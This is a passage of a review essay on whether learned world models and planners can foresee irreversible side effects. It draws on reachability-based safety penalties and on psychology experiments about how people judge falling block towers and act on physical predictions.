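# Can learned world models anticipate irreversible side effects the way people do?

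## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action. Researchers build world models so that a robot or a software agent can predict the results of a plan before carrying it out. One hope is that these predictions will also keep such systems from doing irreversible damage, even when nobody has specified a penalty for it. People seem to avoid such damage around the house without much thought.

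Suppose a robot must fetch a cup from behind a wobbling stack of plates, and the shortest path for its arm brushes the stack. If it has no instructions about the plates, it needs three separate abilities to keep them whole. It has to predict that brushing the stack will bring it down. It has to recognise that it can't undo the breakage, as it could if it had only pushed a napkin aside. And it has to change its plan because of this, by reaching round the stack, moving the plates first, or leaving the cup where it is.

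A robot can have one of these abilities without the others. It might predict in detail how a stack of plates will fall and break, yet treat the broken plates as no different in kind from plates that have moved. Or its internal representation might clearly distinguish a fallen stack from a shifted one, while the part that picks the plan doesn't use that distinction. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring safety from predictive accuracy, because a decision process sits between the prediction and the act. They call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. By that test, getting the pattern on the plates wrong is probably harmless, but misplacing the edge of the stack by two centimetres may change which plan ranks as safest.

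### World models and planners

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, list three properties that distinguish world models from other predictive systems. A world model's predictions depend on the action, it can feed those predictions back in to look many steps ahead, and something downstream uses the result to make decisions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) emphasizes the link to action in particular. By that standard, however convincing its clips of falling plates look, a video generator qualifies only if it shows the plates falling when the arm goes straight ahead and still standing when the arm goes around them.

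Many world models predict a short code for the next camera frame instead of the frame itself. A frame holds thousands of numbers, most of them about glaze and lighting. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses each frame into a code. The space of possible codes is the latent space. One well-known early system, which Zidan and colleagues describe, turned frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Ideally the code keeps the lean of the stack, the one detail that matters for the plates, but a code can lose it and still be good enough for finding the cup.

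Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give about the simplest recipe. Write $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. Then

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the code of the current frame and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted code of the next one. The training data are recordings of frames and actions, with no rewards and no description of any task. The training procedure encodes a frame, predicts the next code, compares it with the code of the frame that actually came next, and adjusts both networks to shrink the squared difference. There is a catch. An encoder that gives every frame the same code makes prediction perfect and the model useless, so Maes and colleagues add a second term that keeps the codes spread out.

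The same approach works at a much larger scale. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video. They used no labels for reward, task or success, and the clips included failures as well as successes. Including failures matters for the plates because if no stack ever falls in the recordings, the model has to learn about falling from another source.

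A planner is the procedure that compares candidate plans and picks one. In both of these systems it starts from a goal image, a picture of the desired end situation, and works roughly like this:

1. It draws many action sequences at random: arm straight ahead, arm to the left, arm up and over.
2. For each sequence the world model produces an imagined future, a chain of predicted codes. Many papers call this a rollout. For the straight path it might run through contact, a leaning stack, plates on the floor and the cup in the gripper.
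3. The planner measures how far the last predicted code lies from the code of the goal image.
4. It keeps the sequences that end closest, draws new ones around them, and repeats.

The robot then carries out the first step or first few steps of the chosen plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Replanning corrects small prediction errors well enough, but it doesn't help much with the stack of plates, because the stack may already be falling when the robot takes the new picture.

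No part of this procedure measures harm. The planner measures distance from the goal, which may mostly reflect how similar two images look. For example, Hu (2026) notes in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* that a cup that has slid and a cup that has tipped over look similar, but only the slide can be undone.

### Side effects, irreversible transitions and reachability

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. An irreversible transition is a change after which the earlier situation cannot be restored. Either can occur without the other, though people often conflate them. If a robot reaching for a cup nudges a stack of plates five centimetres to the left, that is a side effect, but the robot can push the stack back. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the opposite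 example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette, which is irreversible but is what its user asked for. Toppling the plates would be both a side effect and irreversible, the combination designers want to prevent.

Reachability makes "out of reach" precise: it is whether, and how easily, one situation can lead to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of situation $y$ from situation $x$ as

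$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a strategy, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that strategy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. Set $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot needs three steps to push a shifted stack back, the original position has reachability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If the plates have smashed, no number of steps is enough and the value is 0. In the other direction, from standing plates to smashed ones, a single careless step gives 0.9. This lopsidedness is the mark of an irreversible transition, and an ordinary distance, which is the same both ways, has no means of expressing it.

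The maximum in the definition runs over strategies available to this agent, so irreversibility depends partly on the robot. A robot with nimble fingers can restack toppled plastic plates, but one that cannot pick up flat objects cannot undo the damage. The definition also concerns returning to a particular situation, whereas people often care only about getting back to an acceptable one. Wang and colleagues use "recoverability" for the existence of a feasible and timely path to an acceptable state. Breaking cheap plates is recoverable in that sense because a shop sells more of them, but breaking a grandmother's plates is not. Deciding which states are acceptable requires a value judgement that reachability alone does not include.

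It also matters when a side effect becomes irreversible. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot that pulls a mug from a cupboard too fast and brings other dishes down with it. They point out that a robot can already be in a state where failure is unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. A stack of plates reaches that state when it tips past its balance point, before the first plate breaks, so a robot that recognises irreversibility only from broken plates recognises it too late to prevent the damage.

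### Why designers want avoidance without a list of costs

Penalising a robot for breaking plates does not go far towards preventing side effects, because the robot could damage many other things. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a vase in the robot's path in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets, the paint on the walls and much else in the room, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such case. An objective that mentions only the cup in effect gives no weight to anything else, so an agent that optimises it will accept large damage for a tiny gain in speed. Amodei and colleagues link this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how to write down, for every action, all the things it leaves unchanged.

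Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They measure in bits how much information an objective carries about what its designer really prefers, and show that any fixed-length message from which an agent builds that objective must be at least that long. Under their conditions, a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes is safe only if the message is prohibitively long. The argument covers objectives learned from human choices as well as hand-written ones. Their result supports the general doubt about lists more than it applies to the kitchen example, because in their setting random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from extraordinary competence, while a robot can break plates through clumsiness.

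Collecting cost signals can also do damage, because an agent that learns by trial and error how bad it is to break a plate has to break some. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) proposes that agents should do most of their practice inside a world model learned from logged interactions, partly because some real actions are irreversible. Yang treats the model of cost as separate from the models of dynamics and reward. The costs Yang discusses are mainly time and computing, but the separation also applies to plates, because an agent can predict that a plate will break without knowing how much that matters.

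So something has to stand in for the missing measure of harm, and the usual candidate is irreversibility. One reason to expect this to work, from Amodei and colleagues, is that the present state of a room tends to reflect what the people in it want, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, also calls for a general heuristic against side effects, and suggests letting agents learn which of their actions are reversible. The standing objection is that an agent that avoided every irreversible change could not cook an omelette or take out the rubbish. Irreversibility is a reason to check an action more carefully, and a large part of the experiments' purpose is to settle how far it can substitute for a measure of harm.

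### Four levels of supervision

Experiments differ a good deal in how much they tell the system about harm. Four levels cover nearly all of them.

| Level | What people supply | With the plates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost signal or penalty | A number for how bad an event is, or a term that lowers the reward when the agent changes things or closes off options | Minus ten for each broken plate |
| Failure labels | Marks on those recorded observations that show a failure | Pictures of fallen plates, each with the tag "failure" |
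| Goal image | A picture of the desired end situation | A photograph of the cup in the gripper |
| Recorded experience alone | Recordings of actions and what followed them | Hours of video in which stacks sometimes fall and never rise again |

A side-effect penalty of the kind Krakovna and colleagues study doesn't refer to particular objects, because it is meant to spare designers from listing what to protect. It still belongs with the cost signals, since the designer has decided that closing off options lowers the score and by how much.

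Failure labels carry less information and don't indicate how bad a failure is. Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier on examples of safe and unsafe observations, then use the world model's imagined futures to find which earlier situations lead to an unsafe one whatever the robot does. Somebody still had to think of each kind of failure in advance, so the problem of the list remains in a milder form.

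A goal image can contain information about which side effects to avoid. If the photograph shows the cup in the gripper with the plates still standing behind it, every predicted future in which the plates break differs from the goal, so the planner has a reason to avoid it. Cropping the photograph to the cup removes that reason. Two experiments with the same world model could therefore produce different results just because the goal images were cropped differently.

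"Recorded experience alone" describes the source of a system's information about irreversibility. The planner still has to receive a task. Hu's system is given a goal to reach, as is the system in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026). The recordings add the order of events. Fallen plates follow standing plates, and the reverse never happens, so a distance learned from this order can be short from standing to fallen and very long from fallen to standing. People may still help with this learning. Chowdhury and colleagues use the simulator's log of positions to give one part of their system extra examples of moments just before a chance event, though they don't select the examples by how the event turned out.

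A system described as working "without explicit cost signals" may have had failure labels, a goal image or only recorded experience. Results depend on which of these it had, and success with failure labels is not evidence that recorded experience alone would have been enough.

### What would count as "the way people do"

The comparison with people can also mean different things. It could mean similar accuracy, so that a model and a person shown a hundred stacks are right about equally often. Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead. If a person and a model are each right on 75 of the hundred stacks but wrong on different ones, they agree on only 50. If half the stacks fall, and each makes mistakes evenly across those that fall and those that stand, this is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then zero.

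Requiring similar errors is therefore a stricter standard. *Physion* (2021), a benchmark of short physical scenes, scores models on both their accuracy and how closely their mistakes track human ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, build on that benchmark and ask which scenes people and models get wrong, because two systems with the same score may use quite different strategies. If a model made the same errors as people, that would be evidence that it used a similar method. A designer who only wants a robot to avoid breaking plates may not care about the method until the robot meets a stack unlike those it trained on.

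Similar reach matters because people can judge stacks they have never seen before, while a learned model may fail on scenes that are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. On one leading account, people do this by running a few rough, noisy simulations in a mental "intuitive physics engine". In *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) tested networks for this failure by training them on piles of four blocks and then showing them piles of three and five. For the robot, the equivalent test would be a stack of bowls.

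Similar caution concerns which way a judge leans when in doubt, and what it then does. Zhang and colleagues score stable and unstable piles separately, which reveals a lean that overall accuracy would hide. Leaning towards "it will fall" can make a judge less accurate but better at protecting plates. Suppose going round a stack of plates takes a robot five extra seconds, and the owner would rather lose ten minutes (600 seconds) than the plates. The robot should then go round whenever the chance of a fall is above 5 in 600, or about 1 in 120, even though the stack will probably stand at those odds. People already have a sense of how much time the plates are worth, but a robot without a cost signal has no such figure. Any caution it shows has to come from the labels, the goal image, or a learned distance that makes the way back from broken plates to intact ones very long.

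## Laboratory experiments on how people judge whether a stack will fall

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, gave the best-known explanation of how people foresee a collapse. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental mechanism that works much like the software that simulates falling crates in a video game. That software calculates motion in small steps rather than solving an equation for where a crate will end up. At each step, it applies simple rules about gravity and contact to the positions and speeds of all the objects, moving everything forward by a fraction of a second. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had suggested decades earlier that people reason by running small models of the world in their heads. Battaglia and colleagues turned this suggestion into a program that gives a number for each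 tower, and compared the numbers with people's answers.

### From a picture to an answer

A person looking at a tower can't tell exactly where each block sits, or whether someone is about to knock the table. The model represents both kinds of uncertainty with random variation. It answers "will this tower fall?" in four steps:

1. It takes the true three-dimensional arrangement of the blocks and shifts each block at random. A setting called $\sigma$ fixes the typical size of the shift.
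2. It adds a small random force, of size $\phi$, for a draught or a bump that the viewer might allow for.
3. It runs an ordinary physics program on the altered tower and records what share of the blocks fall.
4. It repeats this with new random shifts and forces, and averages the shares.

An example with two blocks shows how this gives a graded answer. A block 10 centimetres wide rests on another, with its centre 1 centimetre inside the supporting edge. It stands, because a block tips only when its centre lies beyond the edge. If we shift the upper block at random with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and ignore the extra forces, five draws might move it towards the edge by 0.4, −1.7, 2.3, −0.6 and 1.5 centimetres. The shifts of 2.3 and 1.5 make the block fall, so it falls in two runs out of five and the answer is 0.4. With thousands of runs the answer would settle at 0.31. Exact physics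 gives 0 whenever the centre is inside the edge, while the noisy answer rises as the centre approaches the edge.

Noise also makes the model underestimate how stable standing towers are. If a tower has four joints, each with 1 centimetre to spare, and the joints are treated as independent for simplicity, all four hold in $0.69^4 \approx 0.23$ of the simulations. A tower that really stands therefore falls in 77% of them. If one joint is instead 1 centimetre past its edge, the real tower falls. It stays up in a simulation only if the noise shifts that joint back within its edge and the other three hold, which happens about 10% of the time. The model will therefore predict that many standing towers fall, and it will make few errors in the other direction.

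### The five experiments

In the first experiment, 13 people rated whether each of 60 ten-block towers would fall, on a scale from 1 to 7, and saw every tower six times. They were right 66% of the time. The model's predictions correlated 0.92 with their average answers when $\sigma$ was a fifth of a block's shorter side and $\phi$ was about the strength of a light tap. The correlation dropped to 0.64 when both settings were zero and the program computed what would happen. The noisy model therefore predicted people's answers, including their mistakes, better than the actual outcomes did.

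Battaglia and colleagues chose $\sigma$ and $\phi$ to fit these answers, so 0.92 is less impressive than it would be as a pure prediction. But nearby settings did almost as well, and the later experiments mostly reused the same values for new questions. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average answers.

| Question | Full model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
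| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| Which way will it fall, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| Which colour falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
| Which colour falls off, if an arrow shows the bump? | 0.86 | 0.58 (ignores obstacles and arrow) |

Ten people turned a line on the screen to show which direction each tower would fall. Their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. The model predicted direction by taking a different measurement from the simulations it had already run.

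The experiments on weight used pairs of towers that had identical shapes and differed only in which blocks were heavy. Heavy blocks weighed ten times as much as light ones, and colour showed which were which. People changed their answers between the two towers, which they would not have done if they had judged by outline alone. The size of the change correlated with the model's at 0.73 for whether the tower would fall and 0.50 for the direction of the fall.

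In the last experiment, which was the hardest test, ten people saw a table holding stacks of red and yellow blocks, imagined a bump strong enough to knock at least one block to the floor, and judged which colour would lose more blocks. The researchers crossed 12 arrangements of blocks with five tables, four of which had low barriers along some edges. In one condition, an arrow showed where the bump would come from. A version of the model that accounted for the barriers but ignored the arrow reached 0.82, which is not reliably worse than the full model's 0.86, so the evidence that people used the barriers is stronger than the evidence that they used the arrow.

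One tower in the first experiment stood, but almost any small shift would have brought it down. It fell in nearly all of the model's runs, and people rated it among the least stable in the set. In the same way, the balanced stones that some artists build look impossible because nearly every similar arrangement would collapse.

Zhang and colleagues measured this bias toward predicting a fall on a larger scale, with 1,000 pictures of four-block piles, half of them stable. People were right about 92.9% of the piles that fell but only 38.0% of those that stood. A noisy simulation scored 99.0% and 40.7%, though nothing in it represents how bad a mistake would be. Uncertainty about the blocks' positions is enough to produce the bias, as in the four-joint example, so the bias is poor evidence that people weigh possible harm.

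### How few simulations a person might run

People don't have time to run thousands of mental simulations at a glance, so Battaglia and colleagues estimated how many they do run from how inconsistent their answers are. If each run ends in a fall with probability $p$, the average of $k$ runs varies between attempts with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For the two-block example, that is about 0.21 with five runs and 0.05 with a hundred. The variation in people's answers matched three to seven runs per judgement, and a model limited to that many runs still predicted the answers well.

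The estimate of the number of simulations assumes that a person's inconsistency comes only from sampling. Lapses of attention or careless use of the scale would add to the inconsistency and make the estimate too low. Battaglia and colleagues call these analyses preliminary.

### Judgement from shape or from memory

Battaglia and colleagues found that the simulations predicted people's answers better than combinations of features such as the number, heights and positions of the blocks. This was true in every experiment and in a follow-up where all the towers had the same height. They tested these features because people might judge a stack from what they have learned about shapes, without imagining any movement.

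Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, revived the idea with a much simpler scene. A single object tilts at the edge of a table, and the viewer judges whether it will fall to the floor or back onto the table. The answer depends on the object's centroid, the point at which its weight balances. Adults and young children, most of them five or six years old, treated two objects with the same centroid alike even though one was taller. When two objects had the same height but different centroids, their true tipping angles were 8.5 degrees apart, but adults' estimates differed by 3.8 degrees and children's did not reliably differ. Models trained only on geometric measurements, with no movement in them, together accounted for 88% of the variation in adults' answers and 83% in children's.

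Liu and colleagues conclude that people may not need simulation for judgements this simple, and leave open whether they need it for several objects. A single object is also a weak test between the two accounts, because the position of the centroid relative to the edge determines the outcome, so a correct simulation would give the same answer as the rule. A geometric check is enough even for a single column of blocks, which will stand if, at each level, everything above balances over the block below. Such a check works much less well for the bumped table, where the answer depends on which blocks hit each other and which barriers they meet. The case for simulation therefore rests more on those later experiments than on the theory's best-known question, whether a stack will fall.

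In the geometry study, adults and children both expected the object to drop to the floor at smaller tilts than it really would. Simple noise doesn't explain this. Noise that is equally likely to tip a single object either way doesn't change the tilt at which people are equally likely to predict either outcome, though noise in a tower with many joints does. Something else must bias these judgements towards the floor, possibly a preference for the safer mistake of expecting a drop that doesn't happen.

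Another alternative to simulation is to recall similar stacks and whether they fell. *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* (Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, 2024) is a later statement of the simulation theory by a group that includes all three of the 2013 authors. They accept that memory works in small cases. For judging which of two colliding objects is heavier, a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions matched human performance. They argue that stacks vary too much for this method. A single column of ten blocks could take almost two million forms, even if a viewer distinguished only five positions for each block above the bottom one.

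That count doesn't rule out memory, because people could judge a new tower by its resemblance to towers they have seen. A neural network trained on many pictures of towers is a more flexible version of the same idea. The 2013 experiment gives better evidence against memory. People saw every tower six times, and after each answer they saw what happened to it. Someone who relied on stored examples should have improved, but Battaglia and colleagues found no improvement. A second group, who got no feedback, gave almost the same answers as the first, with a correlation of 0.95, so people already had whatever they used to judge the towers before the experiment began.

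### Errors that counting simulations should not produce

The findings that are hardest for the theory to explain concern probability judgements that contradict each other. Suppose a person runs ten simulations of a ball near a hole, and in four of them the ball ends up on the grass. The number of runs in which another ball hits it *and* it ends up on the grass can't be more than four. So anyone who judges probability by counting outcomes must rate the combined event as no more likely than the single event. Rating it as more likely is a conjunction fallacy, which psychologists had found in many other kinds of judgement.

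*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) found that people making physical judgements can rate two events together as likelier than one of them alone. Sixty people watched short clips of a cannonball flying towards a falling sphere, each stopped before the two could meet. On average, they put the chance that the sphere would land on the grass at 37.4%. For the same scenes, they put the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then land on the grass at 44.7%. Averaged over all the scenes, 72% of people rated the combination as likelier. A second experiment, with 180 people, tried three wordings in case some people had misread "and", and again found a gap of about seven percentage points.

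A third experiment included still pictures of block towers, each with a red block that might be heavy or light, placed where its weight mattered. On average, 100 people gave a tower a 40.0% chance of standing, but a 44.8% chance of both standing and having a heavy red block. Running only a few mental simulations can't explain this small gap. Someone who runs five fresh simulations for each question will often put the two answers in the wrong order by chance, but over many people and scenes, standing should still come out at least as likely as standing with a heavy red block. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the effect appears in some new kinds of scene and not in others.

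In an earlier paper, *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues tested whether people keep track of the blocks at all. They showed 100 people an unstable ten-block tower and four pictures of fallen blocks, only one of which could have come from that tower. The wrong pictures had a block missing, added, recoloured or changed in shape. People chose correctly in 6.33 of 14 trials on average, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. They did worst when a block had changed shape, which is hard to explain if they were simulating the fall, since shape affects how blocks fall. Asked how they had done the task, 50 said they used rules, 19 described simulating or picturing the fall, and 20 described both. The three groups did equally well.

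Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2019) call this performance exceedingly poor and contrast it with the high performance in the 2013 experiments. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because people did moderately badly at both tasks. A score of 6.33 out of 14 is 27% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. If a guesser would get half of the 2013 towers right, 66% accuracy is 32% of the way. It is also possible that people's mental simulations track each block but that people can't access the details afterwards. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues consider this explanation and find it strained. It would mean that a person can tell whether the tower will fall but not what will happen to one long red block in it.

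### Simulating only part of the scene

In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) proposed that people make the conjunction errors because they simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question, rather than everything in view. On this account, some people leave out the cannonball when a question mentions only the sphere and the grass, but they have to include it when asked about the cannonball hitting the sphere.

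Write $H$ for a hit, $G$ for landing on the grass, and $s$ for the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The judged chance of landing on the grass is then

$$p(G) = s\,\big[p(H)\,p(G\mid H) + (1-p(H))\,p(G\mid \neg H)\big] + (1-s)\,p(G\mid \neg H),$$

while the judged chance of the combination is $p(H)\,p(G\mid H)$. Let the sphere start above the hole, with a 70% chance of a hit, an 80% chance of landing on the grass after a hit, and a 10% chance without one. The combination comes to 0.56. With full simulation the single event comes to 0.59, which is consistent. If people include the cannonball only half the time, the single event drops to about 0.35 and the combination looks far likelier.

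The equation also implies that the error should disappear when the sphere starts over the grass, because the sphere will probably land there anyway and leaving out the cannonball changes little. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes, which combined five starting positions with three paths for the cannonball. They asked each person for all the separate probabilities, so $s$ was the only number left to adjust. The model reproduced the size of the errors and how they varied across the scenes. In the original clips, the sphere was always at least partly over the hole, where the model predicts the largest errors.

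This explains the cannonball result well, but it doesn't obviously explain the result for the tower with the red block. The red block is part of the tower in both questions, and leaving it out would leave a gap. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) mention another possibility, that people run the simulations properly but combine the results in a biased way. Nobody has yet shown that this can also explain the other findings. Accepting partial simulation also has a drawback for the theory. The 2019 paper had treated keeping every interacting object as a basic commitment of the simulation account, and a theory that lets people drop objects is harder to refute unless it specifies in advance when they will, as this version does.

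Partial simulation matters for side effects because they happen to the objects that, on this account, people leave out. Someone thinking about a cup may simulate the cup and the hand but not the plates beside them. They would then need something other than the task to make them simulate the plates. An unstable stack may do this by itself. Uddenberg and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on memory for towers, review earlier studies which found that instability attracts attention and that people find a tilted vase among upright ones faster than an upright one among tilted ones.

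### One mechanism or several

*Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest criticism. Three of these researchers had also worked on the conjunction experiments.

Davis and colleagues argue that simulation is too weak to explain physical reasoning, because people answer many questions that a simulation could answer only slowly or not at all. They also argue that it is too strong, because people make large, systematic errors that an accurate engine would not make. If someone shakes a closed can half full of sand, a simulation has to follow every grain, but a simple rule is enough to conclude that the sand stays in the can. When the layout of a table forces a bouncing ball to reach one target before another, people know this before a simulation of the bounces would show it. Davis and colleagues conclude that simulation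 makes up at most a small part of physical reasoning.

Both sides cite the same experiment with a pendulum whose string is cut in mid-swing. People who draw the path of the falling bob often get even its general shape wrong, but they are much more accurate when they place a bucket to catch it. Davis and colleagues take errors that change so much with the task as a sign of many separate mechanisms. Smith and colleagues think there are two, an accurate engine for predicting realistic scenes and a more abstract system that people use for diagrams and explanations. They point to brain areas that respond more to physical events than to other material and carry information about weight and stability. These areas are evidence that specialised machinery exists, but not of whether it runs simulations or applies rules.

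Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023), in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, compared people's scores across tasks to see whether different physical judgments rely on a shared mental resource. They gave 71 people five tasks, including ones about toppling towers, colliding bowling balls and the weight of a canister, judged from how someone lifts it. People who did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single factor accounted for 32% of the variation in the tower task, about as much as the task's reliability allowed, and for between 21% and 47% in the other four. Mental rotation and working memory explained only a modest part of the variation in scores on a shortened version of the test.

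That version also predicted how well 219 other people judged whether household objects would slide or roll down a ramp. The correlation was only about 0.34, and 0.25 after controlling for mental rotation and memory for faces. These results count against the idea that people learn a separate set of cues for every kind of scene. They aren't evidence for simulation over general physical rules, and Mitko and colleagues don't choose between the two.

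### Unstable towers look steadier in memory

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people directly about falling. In *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026) instead showed 100 people a six-block tower for one second and asked them to rebuild it on screen from memory. Each person did this twice, with a different tower each time. Blocks stayed where people put them, even in precarious positions, and the researchers later ran a physics program on the originals and the copies. Of 56 unstable towers, 36 were more stable when rebuilt, 9 were less stable and 11 were unchanged. With four-block towers, which are easier to hold in short-term memory, the counts were 18, 1 and 13.

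The researchers had expected the reverse, because memory often exaggerates distinctive features. Careless placement of the blocks is an unlikely explanation. Small random errors should make stable towers less stable, and about a third of the copies of stable six-block towers were less stable than the originals, but such errors would rarely steady an unstable tower. People also weren't just building a standard, safe tower, since many of the copies were still unstable, though less so than the originals. Uddenberg and colleagues suggest that people may have an urge to tidy the tower, may remember that each block sat securely on the one beneath it, or may expect things to be stable in general.

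This memory bias is the opposite of the bias in direct judgements, where people expect too many collapses. Both can exist because judging a tower and remembering its shape are different tasks. A person might overestimate the risk that a stack of plates will fall while looking at it, but underestimate that risk when looking away and reaching past the stack from memory, though none of these experiments tested this.

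### Judgements with nothing at stake

Participants in these experiments answered questions about pictures, clips or towers on a screen. The experiments measure only the first of the three abilities that the robot beside the plates needs, predicting what will happen. Participants did not have to judge whether a collapse was permanent, and a fallen block is easy to put back anyway. They also had no reason to prefer one kind of mistake to the other. When Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2019) offered a bonus, they paid it for accuracy, so a needless warning cost participants as much as a missed collapse.

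Three to seven simulations are enough to tell a shaky tower from a solid one, but even if they are accurate, they will usually miss a small risk of a large loss. In the earlier example of the five-second detour, going round the plates was worthwhile once the chance of a fall exceeded 1 in 120. At those odds, a person who ran five simulations would see the stack stand in all five about 96% of the time, and so would have no reason to go round.

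People seem to take such risks seriously. Battaglia and colleagues remark that it is less wise to leave stacked dishes near the edge of a table when children are running about. Perhaps people imagine a harder bump when the dishes matter, or deliberately imagine the worst case, or follow a rule about table edges that needs no simulation. Ratings from 1 to 7 can't distinguish these explanations, because a person who answers 3 for both might walk straight past a stack of empty boxes but go well round a stack of china. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the stack the same, change how much harm its collapse would do, and watch what people do.

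## Experiments in which people act on what they foresee

Someone reaching past a stack of plates has to predict what their own movement will do to it, which is different from predicting whether it would fall by itself. Some experiments ask people to predict the effects of an action, and a few let them carry it out. These experiments provide better evidence that foresight guides behaviour than ratings of how stable a tower looks, but they provide much less evidence about whether people use foresight to avoid damaging things that nobody mentioned.

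### Judging what a block holds up

Zhou, Smith and colleagues (2023) based *Mental Jenga* on the game in which players try to pull blocks out of a tower without bringing it down. In their account, one block keeps another from falling if the other would fall without it. They propose that people judge this by imagining the scene without the block and running the intuitive physics engine on what is left.

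Participants saw pictures of stable piles of blocks on a table, each with one black block among red ones. One group clicked on every red block they thought would fall off the table if the black one weren't there. A second group estimated how many would fall, and a third rated how responsible the black block was for the red ones staying on the table. The first experiment had 104 people after exclusions and used 42 piles. A physics program had made each pile by dropping 20 blocks at random.

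The people who clicked on blocks were right 77% of the time, and 83% in a second experiment with hand-built towers. In the first experiment, someone who never clicked on anything would have scored about 84%, because only about one red block in six would really have fallen. People in that experiment correctly judged 67% of the blocks that would fall and 79% of those that would stay.

This differs a good deal from the bias towards predicting collapse that Zhang and colleagues measured, where people missed few real falls. In *Mental Jenga*, people knew that the tower was standing and had to pick out particular blocks. How strongly people expect a fall seems to depend on the question they are asked, so a fixed tendency to expect the worst probably doesn't explain how they avoid breaking real plates.

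Unlike the 2013 model, the simulation model in this study gives small upward pushes to the blocks above the black one, as a hand might when pulling it out. It also includes uncertainty about positions and collisions. Versions without the pushes generally fitted people's answers worse than versions without uncertainty about positions. People may therefore allow for a clumsy removal as well as for the missing block, though the pushes could also be making up for other uncertainty that the model leaves out.

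The full model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who clicked on each block in the first experiment, and at 0.84 in the second. An alternative model that used only visible features, such as height and distance from the table's edge, reached 0.76 and 0.70. Both models did badly on some scenes. In a third experiment, people made judgments about a single white block. Their accuracy was only 61% on a measure that gives partial credit for partial confidence.

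Across the three experiments, one group's predictions of what would fall correlated between 0.84 and 0.93 with another group's ratings of responsibility. People evidently connect what a block is doing now with what would happen without it, and a robot needs to make the same connection before it pulls out the bottom plate. In one scene, however, people gave the white block a 53% chance of falling but rated the black block's responsibility at only 18 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people spread responsibility out when several other blocks lie along the chain of events. Many side effects happen through such a chain, as when an arm pushes a jug and the jug pushes the plates. If people's care depends more on how responsible they feel than on the damage they predict, they may take too little care to avoid indirect damage. One scene isn't enough to establish that, and nobody in the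 experiment had to act.

Zhou and colleagues also note that a light switch can be flipped back, but putting a block back often won't restore a tower, because the tower may have collapsed in the meantime. They asked participants about falling and responsibility, so the results don't show how much weight people give to that difference.

### Acting when failure costs nothing

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes Virtual Tools, a computer game in which people act on a physical scene. Each level shows a red object, a green goal area and three unfamiliar tools. The player places one tool somewhere in the scene, and then the program starts the physics simulation. If the red object misses the goal, the player can reset the level and try again. The researchers gave 94 people 14 levels each. On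 average, people solved 81% of them and made 4.5 attempts per level. Everyone solved the easiest level, and 31% solved the hardest.

Allen and colleagues explain this with a model that repeats three steps:

1. It proposes an action, usually placing a tool above or below some movable object.
2. It runs four noisy simulations of that action and scores the results.
3. It shifts its later proposals towards actions that scored well, whether in simulation or in the game.

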